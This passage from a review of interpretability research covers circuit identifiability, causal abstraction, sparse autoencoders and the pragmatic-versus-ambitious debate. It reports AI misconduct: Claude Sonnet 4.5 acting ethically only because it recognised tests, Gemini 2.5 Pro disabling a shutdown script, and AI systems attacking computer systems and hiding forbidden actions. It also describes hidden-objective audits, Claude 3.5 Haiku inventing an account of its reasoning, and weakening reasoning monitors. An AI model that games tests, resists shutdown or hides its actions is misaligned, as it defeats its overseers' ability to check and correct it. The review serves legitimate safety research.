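Repeating the search on other logical operations made the problem look worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

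These numbers partly reflect how simple the task is. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit has few chances to fail, and many of the 45,543 interpretations must be minor variations. Networks that had to learn several operations at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four operations. A language model has to learn vastly more, which could reduce the number of alternative explanations, but it is also much larger, which could increase it. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers.

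Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one extra node. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of two equally simple explanations that are mirror images of each other, so neither can be preferred for its simplicity.

That paper proposes treating an explanation as a set of answers to questions about the network. Its error is

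L(e) = average over the questions of D(network's answer, explanation's answer)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error. If several tie because the network has redundant mechanisms, the remedy is to ask more searching questions. On the dial, asking only for the answer to 3 + 5 can't separate the clock from the pizza, but asking for the score of 1 + 7 can. Asking fewer questions never helps, since every explanation that fitted perfectly before will still fit. If several explanations remain after all this, researchers should report the whole set instead of picking one.

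Having several explanations for the same behaviour may not matter. Two explanations may be equally useful if both predict what a model will do and how to change it. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that refer to different underlying quantities and predict the same results. But someone who claims to have found *the* algorithm in a network needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

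### Mappings that make any algorithm fit

Causal abstraction provides a precise definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. There must be a mapping τ from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, and a mapping ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

In other words, changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then changing the algorithm. Interchange interventions test this equation on samples. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that the equation alone doesn't show where in the network each variable is. A stricter version assigns a separate group of neurons to every variable. But variables are usually spread across neurons, so researchers first transform the activations, often by rotating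 them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that there can be more than one mapping between a network and an algorithm.

The definition says nothing about how complicated the transformation may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit, any network can be mapped to any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

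- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

If a network's state identifies the input, a powerful enough transformation can work out the input, calculate whatever variable the algorithm calls for, and find a state that leads to the required output. The transformation then performs the computation attributed to the network.

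Suppose a network on the dial uses the clock algorithm with a single circle, but a researcher claims that it separately calculates the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. For 3 + 5, the remainders are 2 and 0. If the researcher changes the first remainder to 1, the hypothesis predicts an answer of 4. The network stores only an angle, so it has no separate remainder to change. But a flexible transformation can look up the prediction for the state at 240 degrees and move the state to 120 degrees, which is 4 o'clock. The hypothesis then passes the test even though the network doesn't calculate the two remainders.

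Sutter and colleagues also showed this in experiments on the IOI task, using a hypothesis about the order in which the names appear. A flexible transformation gave perfect results even for language models with random weights, and it fitted the algorithm to two small trained models that can't do the task. With linear transformations, the scores tracked the model's progress during training. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitively reassuring but couldn't justify it formally. Limiting researchers to linear transformations would also rule out any variable that a model stores non-linearly. They call the choice between flexible and linear transformations the non-linear representation dilemma.

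### On what grounds to restrict the mapping

Philosophers had a similar argument. John Searle suggested in 1992 that, with a loose enough mapping, the wall behind him could count as running a word processor. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the same causal relationships as the parts of the program. The theorem is a problem for this reply because the mappings the theorem allows do preserve those causal relationships.

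Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the result but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is useless. In their view, a network may well implement every algorithm in a minimal sense, since even a bizarre mapping gives a researcher some control over the network, but such an implementation may explain very little. If somebody only wanted to understand one fixed list of inputs and outputs, there would be little reason to require more. In practice, though, people have seen only a small sample of what a model does and want to know what it will do in other cases or after more training.

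Geiger and colleagues therefore want mappings that use the system's own representations, because only these are likely to hold for new inputs. They give the example of a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relationship, such as "same" or "different". If the child really compares relationships, the skill should carry over from faces to arrows. Linear mappings have some appeal for this reason, since later parts of a network can easily read linearly encoded information. But they don't treat linearity as a rule, and they expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks.

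One could apply this test to the dial by fitting the transformation only on sums that don't involve 11, then testing it on sums that do. A transformation that has found the network's angles should still work, because 11 has its place on the circle, whereas a lookup table would fail because it has no entry for 11. Sutter and colleagues saw this kind of failure in the IOI task, where their flexible transformation did badly on names it hadn't been trained on.

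Geiger and colleagues also defend explanations that fit slightly less well. If a network gets 1 + 7 wrong, the explanation that it adds hours is false for that sum, while a more complicated rule might match all its answers. But the answer counts as a mistake only under the simpler explanation, which may also better predict the network's answers to untried sums.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that linear mappings can still mislead. The paper tested the absurd hypothesis that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". No competent model of English follows this rule. But a model may have one direction that distinguishes men from women and another that controls the verb, and a linear mapping can connect them.

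Suppose the reading along the gender direction is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the reading along the verb direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The mapping describes each state by two numbers, the gender reading and the verb reading minus the gender reading. For a sentence about a man, with a singular verb, these are −1 and 0. The researcher changes the first number to +1, the value for a woman, and leaves the second at 0. Converting back gives a verb reading of 0 + 1 = +1, which is plural. Gender appears to control the verb only because the mapping links the two readings.

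With a mapping of this kind, Sutter, Yao and colleagues got strong effects for the gender rule in a model with a billion parameters. They then tested the hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B carries the 1 when it adds two-digit numbers. This hypothesis had done poorly in earlier tests but looked much better with a slightly more flexible linear mapping. However, when they removed the two dimensions that the mapping relied on, the model's addition accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The more natural reading is that the model doesn't use those dimensions to carry the 1, although it could be compensating for their loss. By contrast, removing the angle from a clock network with one circle would make addition impossible.

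The false carry feature also passed on sums held out from training, so testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough to meet Geiger and colleagues' standard. Researchers should also try inputs that differ in some relevant way, and check what happens when the supposed variable is missing. They can also test a deliberately absurd hypothesis with the same type of mapping, because if it passes, a sensible hypothesis passing is little evidence for it.

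### Choosing between explanations that fit

When several theories fit the same data, scientists in other fields choose between them partly by other qualities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic, separately propose criteria for a good one, drawing on four traditions in the philosophy of science. Bayesians judge an explanation by how probable it is given the evidence. Followers of Thomas Kuhn value qualities such as accuracy, simplicity and scope. The physicist David Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing a detail would spoil it. Philosophers in the fourth tradition look for general laws.

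These criteria work well for the constant-attention network. The clock explanation is perhaps simpler, but the pizza explanation is more accurate and harder to vary, because without the averaging step it no longer explains why nearly opposite inputs cause trouble. The approximate remainder theorem has wider scope because it covers both kinds of network, and it comes closest to a general law. The criteria therefore don't always favour the same explanation, and a researcher has to decide which criteria matter most. When two explanations are mirror images, the criteria can't distinguish them.

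Ayonrinde and Jaburi are particularly hopeful about compact proofs, the approach that Wu and colleagues used for shuffles. Requiring a short proof favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. Jaburi also worked on the shuffle study, so the recommendation isn't independent of it. Nobody has yet produced a comparable proof for a large language model.

Chalmers returned to the subject in 2025, arguing that researchers should try to explain AI systems the way people usually explain each other, by propositional attitudes such as believing that it is raining or wanting to stay dry. He proposes "thought logging" as a goal, which means recording a system's relevant attitudes over time. Most current methods do not achieve this. For example, an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge indicates that the bridge is somehow relevant, but not whether the model treats some statement about it as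 true or as something to bring about.

Describing a network by what it judges to be true adds little in the case of modular addition. One can say that the network judges 3 + 5 to be 8 whether it uses the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm or a lookup table. Such descriptions are more useful in cases like the one where Claude Opus 4.6 answered 491 although its tool had returned 492, because a list of neurons wouldn't have shown whether the model had noticed the mismatch. Natural language autoencoders produce something like a log of the model's thoughts, but the log contains too many false statements to be relied on yet.

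### Different questions about the same network

Pluralists argue that there is no single correct explanation of a network, because people ask different questions about it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view, but adds that once researchers have fixed the question and the kind of answer they will accept, which explanation is best becomes an objective matter. For a network on the dial that uses the pizza algorithm, the questions might include these:

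| Question | Description that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| What will it answer to a sum nobody has tried? | It adds hours and wraps round at 12 |
| Why is its score for 2 + 6 lower than for 4 + 4? | It averages two points on a circle |
| How many circles would it need on a larger dial? | It combines approximate cosets |
| Which weights would one change to alter an answer? | A circuit of particular neurons |

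All four descriptions can be true at once, so a researcher who prefers one needn't reject the others. Some of the field's arguments are therefore less serious than they appear. For instance, the dispute over whether the clock and the pizza are really one algorithm is largely about which differences matter for the question being studied.

Pluralism doesn't help with explanations that compete to answer the same question. The clock and pizza algorithms make different predictions about 1 + 7, so they can't both describe how a network uses a given circle. Méloux and colleagues held the question and the type of explanation fixed and still found thousands of incompatible answers. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that run several algorithms in parallel, so the claim that a network uses the clock algorithm could be true of one circle and false of another.

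## How much understanding is enough: complete or practical aims

A researcher who has explained one circle in a network that adds hours still has the other circles to explain, and there is far more to explain in a language model. Researchers have to stop at some point, but they disagree about where. Some want to explain everything a model does. Others want to understand only enough to catch a model lying or change an unwanted behaviour, even if most of the model remains unexplained. In December 2025, a team at Google DeepMind and a researcher at OpenAI published opposing answers within a week of each other.

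### Why DeepMind's team changed course

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had moved from complete reverse-engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They were disappointed by the field's progress towards complete understanding, including their own. SAEs still made large errors, and it was hard to get a clean result by removing a component because other components compensated for the loss (self-repair). Most existing techniques also struggled with newer models, which wrote long chains of reasoning and used tools over many turns.

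They also concluded that they had been wrong to judge SAEs by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of features. A lower error is better, but nobody could say how low it had to be, or what an SAE with that error would be good for.

Their remedy is to choose a long-term goal and a "proxy task" that researchers can attempt on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. Researchers must choose the task carefully, because a lie detector that responds only to thoughts like "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss a model that lies without such an explicit thought. A proxy task can also test understanding directly, for example by asking which small change to a prompt will stop a model from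 deceiving people.

Their main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on this model, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. But the model had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, a procedure one can write as

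v = h(prompt that suggests a test) − h(prompt that doesn't)

h′ = h − αv

where h is an activation and α sets the strength of the steering. With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAE features did no better than this simple vector, and nobody needed to know how the model recognises a test. The vector might have contained something about misbehaviour itself, which would have raised the rate artificially. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened, but consider it an important thing to check.

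In another example, the researchers didn't need access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down partway through a series of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's reasoning, probing and steering, and designing new ones only if these fail.

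This advice depends partly on models continuing to write down what they are thinking. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

Nanda and colleagues also suggest checking after about two weeks whether an open-ended project has led to anything testable. A reader objected in a comment on the post that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have got nowhere if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. Yet their own best example, the work on Sonnet 4.5, began when somebody wondered what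 would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told them that practical tasks help his team check findings, but don't particularly help the team arrive at them.

### How SAEs compare with simpler methods

Before the December post, the DeepMind team had tried SAEs on a practical task. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues built detectors for harmful intent in users' requests. They hoped that a detector made of a few readable features would ignore accidental patterns in its training data and so work better on unfamiliar kinds of request.

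An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit its training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The linear probe also got worse on unfamiliar requests when the researchers trained it on the SAE's reconstructions, so the SAE had discarded useful information. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then lowered the priority of SAE research, though it still found SAEs useful for spotting flaws in datasets.

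*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result across 113 datasets, which makes it less likely that the earlier negative result was due to the task. The paper included conditions in which SAEs might be expected to help, such as scarce data and wrong labels. SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to the other available methods did not consistently improve results. Nanda and colleagues mention a study in which SAEs were better than other methods at detecting personal information, although they did worse on the English-only data.

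For steering, the standard comparison is *AxBench* (2025), in which Wu, Arora and colleagues tried to make two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

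If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. The average scores were:

| Method | Score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.89 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned direction introduced in the same paper | 0.54 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.17 |

SAEs also did poorly at detecting concepts, scoring about 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference-between-averages method scored 0.94.

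Later work showed that part of the problem was how researchers choose SAE features. An automatic label usually describes the text that activates a feature, but steering depends on what the feature does to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that few features are good both for recognising input text and for steering output. When they discarded features with little effect on the relevant output, steering scores rose two- to threefold, which made SAEs competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. However, even tripling a score of 0.17 leaves it well below the score for prompting.

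Prompting also has a weakness that average scores can hide: a user can write a prompt that overrides the developer's. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues trained steering vectors that narrowed the gap with prompting. When they used the vectors to suppress a concept, the effect survived attacks that defeated an instruction in the prompt. Developers who expect users to resist an instruction therefore have a reason to intervene on activations, though they should use a prompt if they only want a model to mention bridges.

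*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging internal methods by whether they beat simpler ones. Internal methods take extra work, so under this standard the projects that survive will be the ones that improved a score, whether or not they explained anything. The objection is fair when the aim is an explanation, but it is weaker for SAEs used as detectors, which can be judged by how well they detect.

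### Where looking inside helped

Internal methods have done better when researchers didn't know in advance what was wrong, or couldn't collect data to fix it. For example, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applied a technique called SHIFT to a classifier trained on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by learning either profession or gender, and it mostly learned gender.

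To correct this, they traced the SAE features that the classifier relied on, read what each one responded to, and removed those that had nothing to do with profession. They then tested the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated:

| Classifier | Correct profession | Agrees with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 87% |
| After removing features | 88% | 54% |
| After removing features and retraining | 93% | 52% |
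| Trained on balanced data | 93% | 49% |

The researchers therefore matched the performance of a classifier trained on balanced data without having any such data themselves. An ordinary probe would have learned the same shortcut, so this is a real advantage, but it is a single result on a very small model. It is also hard to say which SAEs are best for this purpose, because one of the two SAEBench measures that Chanin advised researchers to drop is an automated version of SHIFT.

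Audits test whether researchers can find something others have hidden. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, would score highly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

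The result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't isolate the value of interpretability. Nanda and colleagues point out that a small part of the training data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to an elaborate text search. A naturally misaligned model might have no such documents in its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later partly addressed this problem by giving AI agents a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, and having them audit a deliberately misaligned model. These agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed without the training data, even though NLA descriptions contain many false statements, which an auditor can tolerate if there are other ways to check them.

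### The case for complete understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Leo Gao of OpenAI, 2025) defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. Gao compares practical methods to debugging a program with print statements. Each one reveals a little, and over many attempts the programmer may build up a misleading picture. Full understanding is more like using a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at every step and exposes the programmer's unnoticed mistaken assumptions. It would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is waiting for a chance to misbehave.

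Gao also argues that future models may be very different from today's. A developer who doesn't know why a safety method works has little warning of when it will fail, just as someone who changes settings until a program works again won't know when it will next break. For example, a steering vector that suppresses test recognition in Sonnet 4.5 might do nothing in a later model.

Nanda and colleagues think it is easy to do research without making real progress, but Gao replies that work on complete understanding has good measurements of its own. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its written explanation and see how much worse the model gets, or they can apply causal scrubbing to a circuit. According to Gao, every existing method scored zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to start with weaker versions and tighten them over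 time. Goodfire's repair test, which replaced neurons' strong activations with guesses from their descriptions, is a weaker version of the first test.

A commenter on the essay questions whether complete understanding is possible, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no person could hold it all in their head. Gao could instead require only that a person be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires knowing the whole model. If Gao settles for answers that are only more reliable, the commenter sees little difference from the practical approach. Gao accepts that the goal might be impossible but argues that the potential benefit makes it worth trying.

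### Training models to have few connections

Gao's main technical evidence comes from models designed to be easy to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

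They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they learned which nodes they could switch off while keeping the loss at 0.15, where the right answer typically has a probability of about 86%. They switched off the nodes outside the circuit by replacing each node's value with its average over ordinary training text. A node here is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is a single weight, whereas each node in the IOI circuit is a whole attention head with 64 channels.

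The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

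Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to mean a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly closes two. With 20 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.1, and the model should mistake the nested list for a flat one. The researchers predicted this kind of failure from the circuit, and the full model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is much stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score, since there is little reason to expect the mistake without knowing about the averaging.

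The explanations still have limits. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, then spent about a day interpreting each by hand. The string circuit uses only 9 of its components' 41 connections to the rest of the model, and some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. Gao acknowledges in an essay that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to understand than those in the published circuits.

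The loss of capability is the bigger obstacle. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes a model's circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both, but the researchers could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and use, and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models.

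They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. A run can start in one model and continue in the other, and training rewards outputs that still match the ordinary model's. The results are preliminary. If bridges worked well, the sparse model would be another kind of replacement model, and researchers would have to check whether it computes its answers the same way the original does.

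*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up that looked beyond selected circuits, tested whether single weights have explanations. It used one of Gao and colleagues' models and a pair of small story-writing models, one sparse and one ordinary. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which wasn't true of ordinary models. The relevant measure is the share of non-zero weights, because a weight of zero needs no explanation and nearly all the weights in the sparsest models are zero.

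In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) pursue the same goal in a model with ordinary weights. They hope to read a network like a program, with a description that holds in every context. This is difficult partly because features share the limited space of the residual stream, so some connections between them are accidental and either useless or harmful. If researchers could identify these "interference weights", they could remove them and keep the connections that matter. Turner and colleagues scored each weight by how much it affects the output and whether it helps. But their transformer has only one layer, about the same depth as the models Elhage and colleagues started with in 2021.

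### Easy behaviours, small models and complex systems

Much of the best evidence for circuits comes from simple tasks such as closing quotation marks, choosing between two names or adding small numbers. Critics complain that researchers choose behaviours because those behaviours are easy to explain, then treat the results as progress towards explaining difficult ones. Nanda and colleagues now hold work on toy models and GPT-2 Small to a higher standard, because the findings may be quirks that don't carry over to the best models.

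Gao answers that researchers can learn how to do this work on small models. A fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, the first in OpenAI's GPT series (2018), could reveal recurring patterns that make GPT-2 easier to explain. The bracket circuit gives this some support because its weakness also appeared in ordinary models. Induction heads are less encouraging, since their importance changes with model size.

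In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that a large model's behaviour emerges from so many weak interactions that there may be no short account of its mechanism. They think researchers should start with high-level representations spread across many neurons instead of working up from small parts.

The size of language models is a strong argument against a complete explanation that a person could read, but a much weaker one against a useful explanation of one behaviour. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while a long book takes up about one megabyte, so a book-length explanation would have to be about 140,000 times shorter than the model. But an explanation doesn't have to reproduce the model. Much of those 140 gigabytes must store facts about minor towns and the like, which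 someone investigating deception can usually leave out.

Nanda and colleagues similarly suspect that networks contain some clear structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure and made little progress on the rest. They agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott about complete explanations but not about the value of studying mechanisms. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 used a single high-level direction, the kind of method Hendrycks and Hiscott favour.

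*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to the charge that the field has produced little of use by listing improvements that came from it, including better state space models (an alternative to the transformer) after the discovery of induction heads. These are good examples of usefulness, but they don't show that researchers can explain a whole model. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* concedes that errors in the tools rule out very confident conclusions, even if models make no attempt to hide their thoughts. It still recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several.

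### Six research orientations

The choice isn't only between practical and complete aims. Barez and colleagues describe six orientations, by which they mean research programmes with their own goals and assumptions, and rate each one:

| Orientation | Aim | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve safety tasks without complete understanding | Short | High | Medium |
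| Ambitious | Explain all of a model's computations | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how mechanisms form during training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and shape what training will produce | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Have AI systems find and test explanations | Short | Medium | Low |

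Developmental research looks for signs that a model is reorganising itself, such as a sudden change in a measure of its effective complexity. Research across time uses similar evidence but aims to prevent problems. For example, developers can filter dangerous information out of the training data, which makes it much harder to teach the model that information later. Barez and colleagues also cite internal features that sometimes revealed misalignment before behavioural tests did. Both kinds of research need copies of a model saved throughout its training, which few outsiders can get.

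Introspective methods are the easiest to use, because anyone can ask a model why it gave an answer. But a model can make up a plausible reason, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it said it had carried the 1 in an addition problem. Training can make such reports more accurate, but they can't establish that a model has no hidden goal. Automated methods can label millions of features, but one systematic mistake could affect all the labels. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts check a random sample of explanations, for instance 5%, without knowing which have already passed other tests.

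The ratings are judgements, and the "high" rating for ambitious research is especially easy to misread. A complete explanation of a model would reveal any deception, but no one has such an explanation, and a partial one could miss it. The orientations also overlap. For example, Goodfire's AI agents automate part of an ambitious programme, and Barez and colleagues note that weight-sparse models pursue the ambitious goal through a practical change in design.

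### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic had long been the main centre of the ambitious programme, with its work on induction heads, SAEs and attribution graphs. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the interpretability team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on basic research into how models think and generalise.

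One reason is to investigate damage that Claude and other AI systems have done. They have attacked the computer systems of real people and organisations and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. An investigator wants to know what the model was thinking and what in its situation led it to act, which its outputs may not show. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

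The change partly reflects a judgement about what is feasible. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In October, Cammarata had drawn the opposite conclusion from language models' neurons, suggesting that the outlook might be far better than researchers had thought.

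Anthropic's decision carries some weight as evidence because few groups have worked more on complete explanations. But urgency would justify much of the change even if a complete explanation were possible in 20 years. Gao says that the December 2025 essay is a personal opinion and not necessarily the view of OpenAI's interpretability team, so the essay doesn't show that OpenAI takes the opposite side.

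### Disagreements about facts and about goals

Some of the dispute is about facts that future research could settle:

| Question | Practical view | Ambitious view | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers explain a large model almost completely? | It looks far out of reach | It may be possible, and recent progress is good | Small circuits in weight-sparse models; no complete explanation of a large model |
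| Will simple methods work on future models? | Probably on the first dangerous ones, which should resemble today's | Many of them will break | Written reasoning is becoming less informative, while probes and steering still work in many cases |
| What shows that an explanation is right? | It helps with a task or predicts the result of an experiment | It passes ever stricter tests of faithfulness | High faithfulness can be misleading, and steering can work for the wrong reasons |

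The positions in the last row conflict less than they seem to. The prediction about long lists would satisfy both sides, because it follows from a detailed mechanism and concerns the model's behavior. Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome a very complex method, including one from ambitious research, if it verifiably worked on an important task.

Other disagreements are about goals, so experiments can't settle them. Nanda and colleagues want their work to pay off within about ten years, and they give extra weight to the next two to five because they think very powerful AI could arrive in that time. Someone who expects it much later, or who mainly wants to know how networks work, can accept all their evidence and still choose the slower programme. The two sides also want different kinds of assurance. An auditor can show that a model has a hidden goal by finding one good lead and confirming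 it, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every place a goal could be, which would take something close to complete understanding.

Neither side wants the other to stop, and Nanda and colleagues, who call complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, are arguing only about where one more researcher would do the most good. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each camp is right about something important but also misses something. It accompanies the release of Predictive Concept Decoders, which compress a model's activations into a short list of concepts and train a second model to answer questions about behaviour from that list. The training rewards correct predictions of what the model will do, as the practical camp would want, but it produces one system that can answer many questions, so a researcher doesn't have to solve each task separately.
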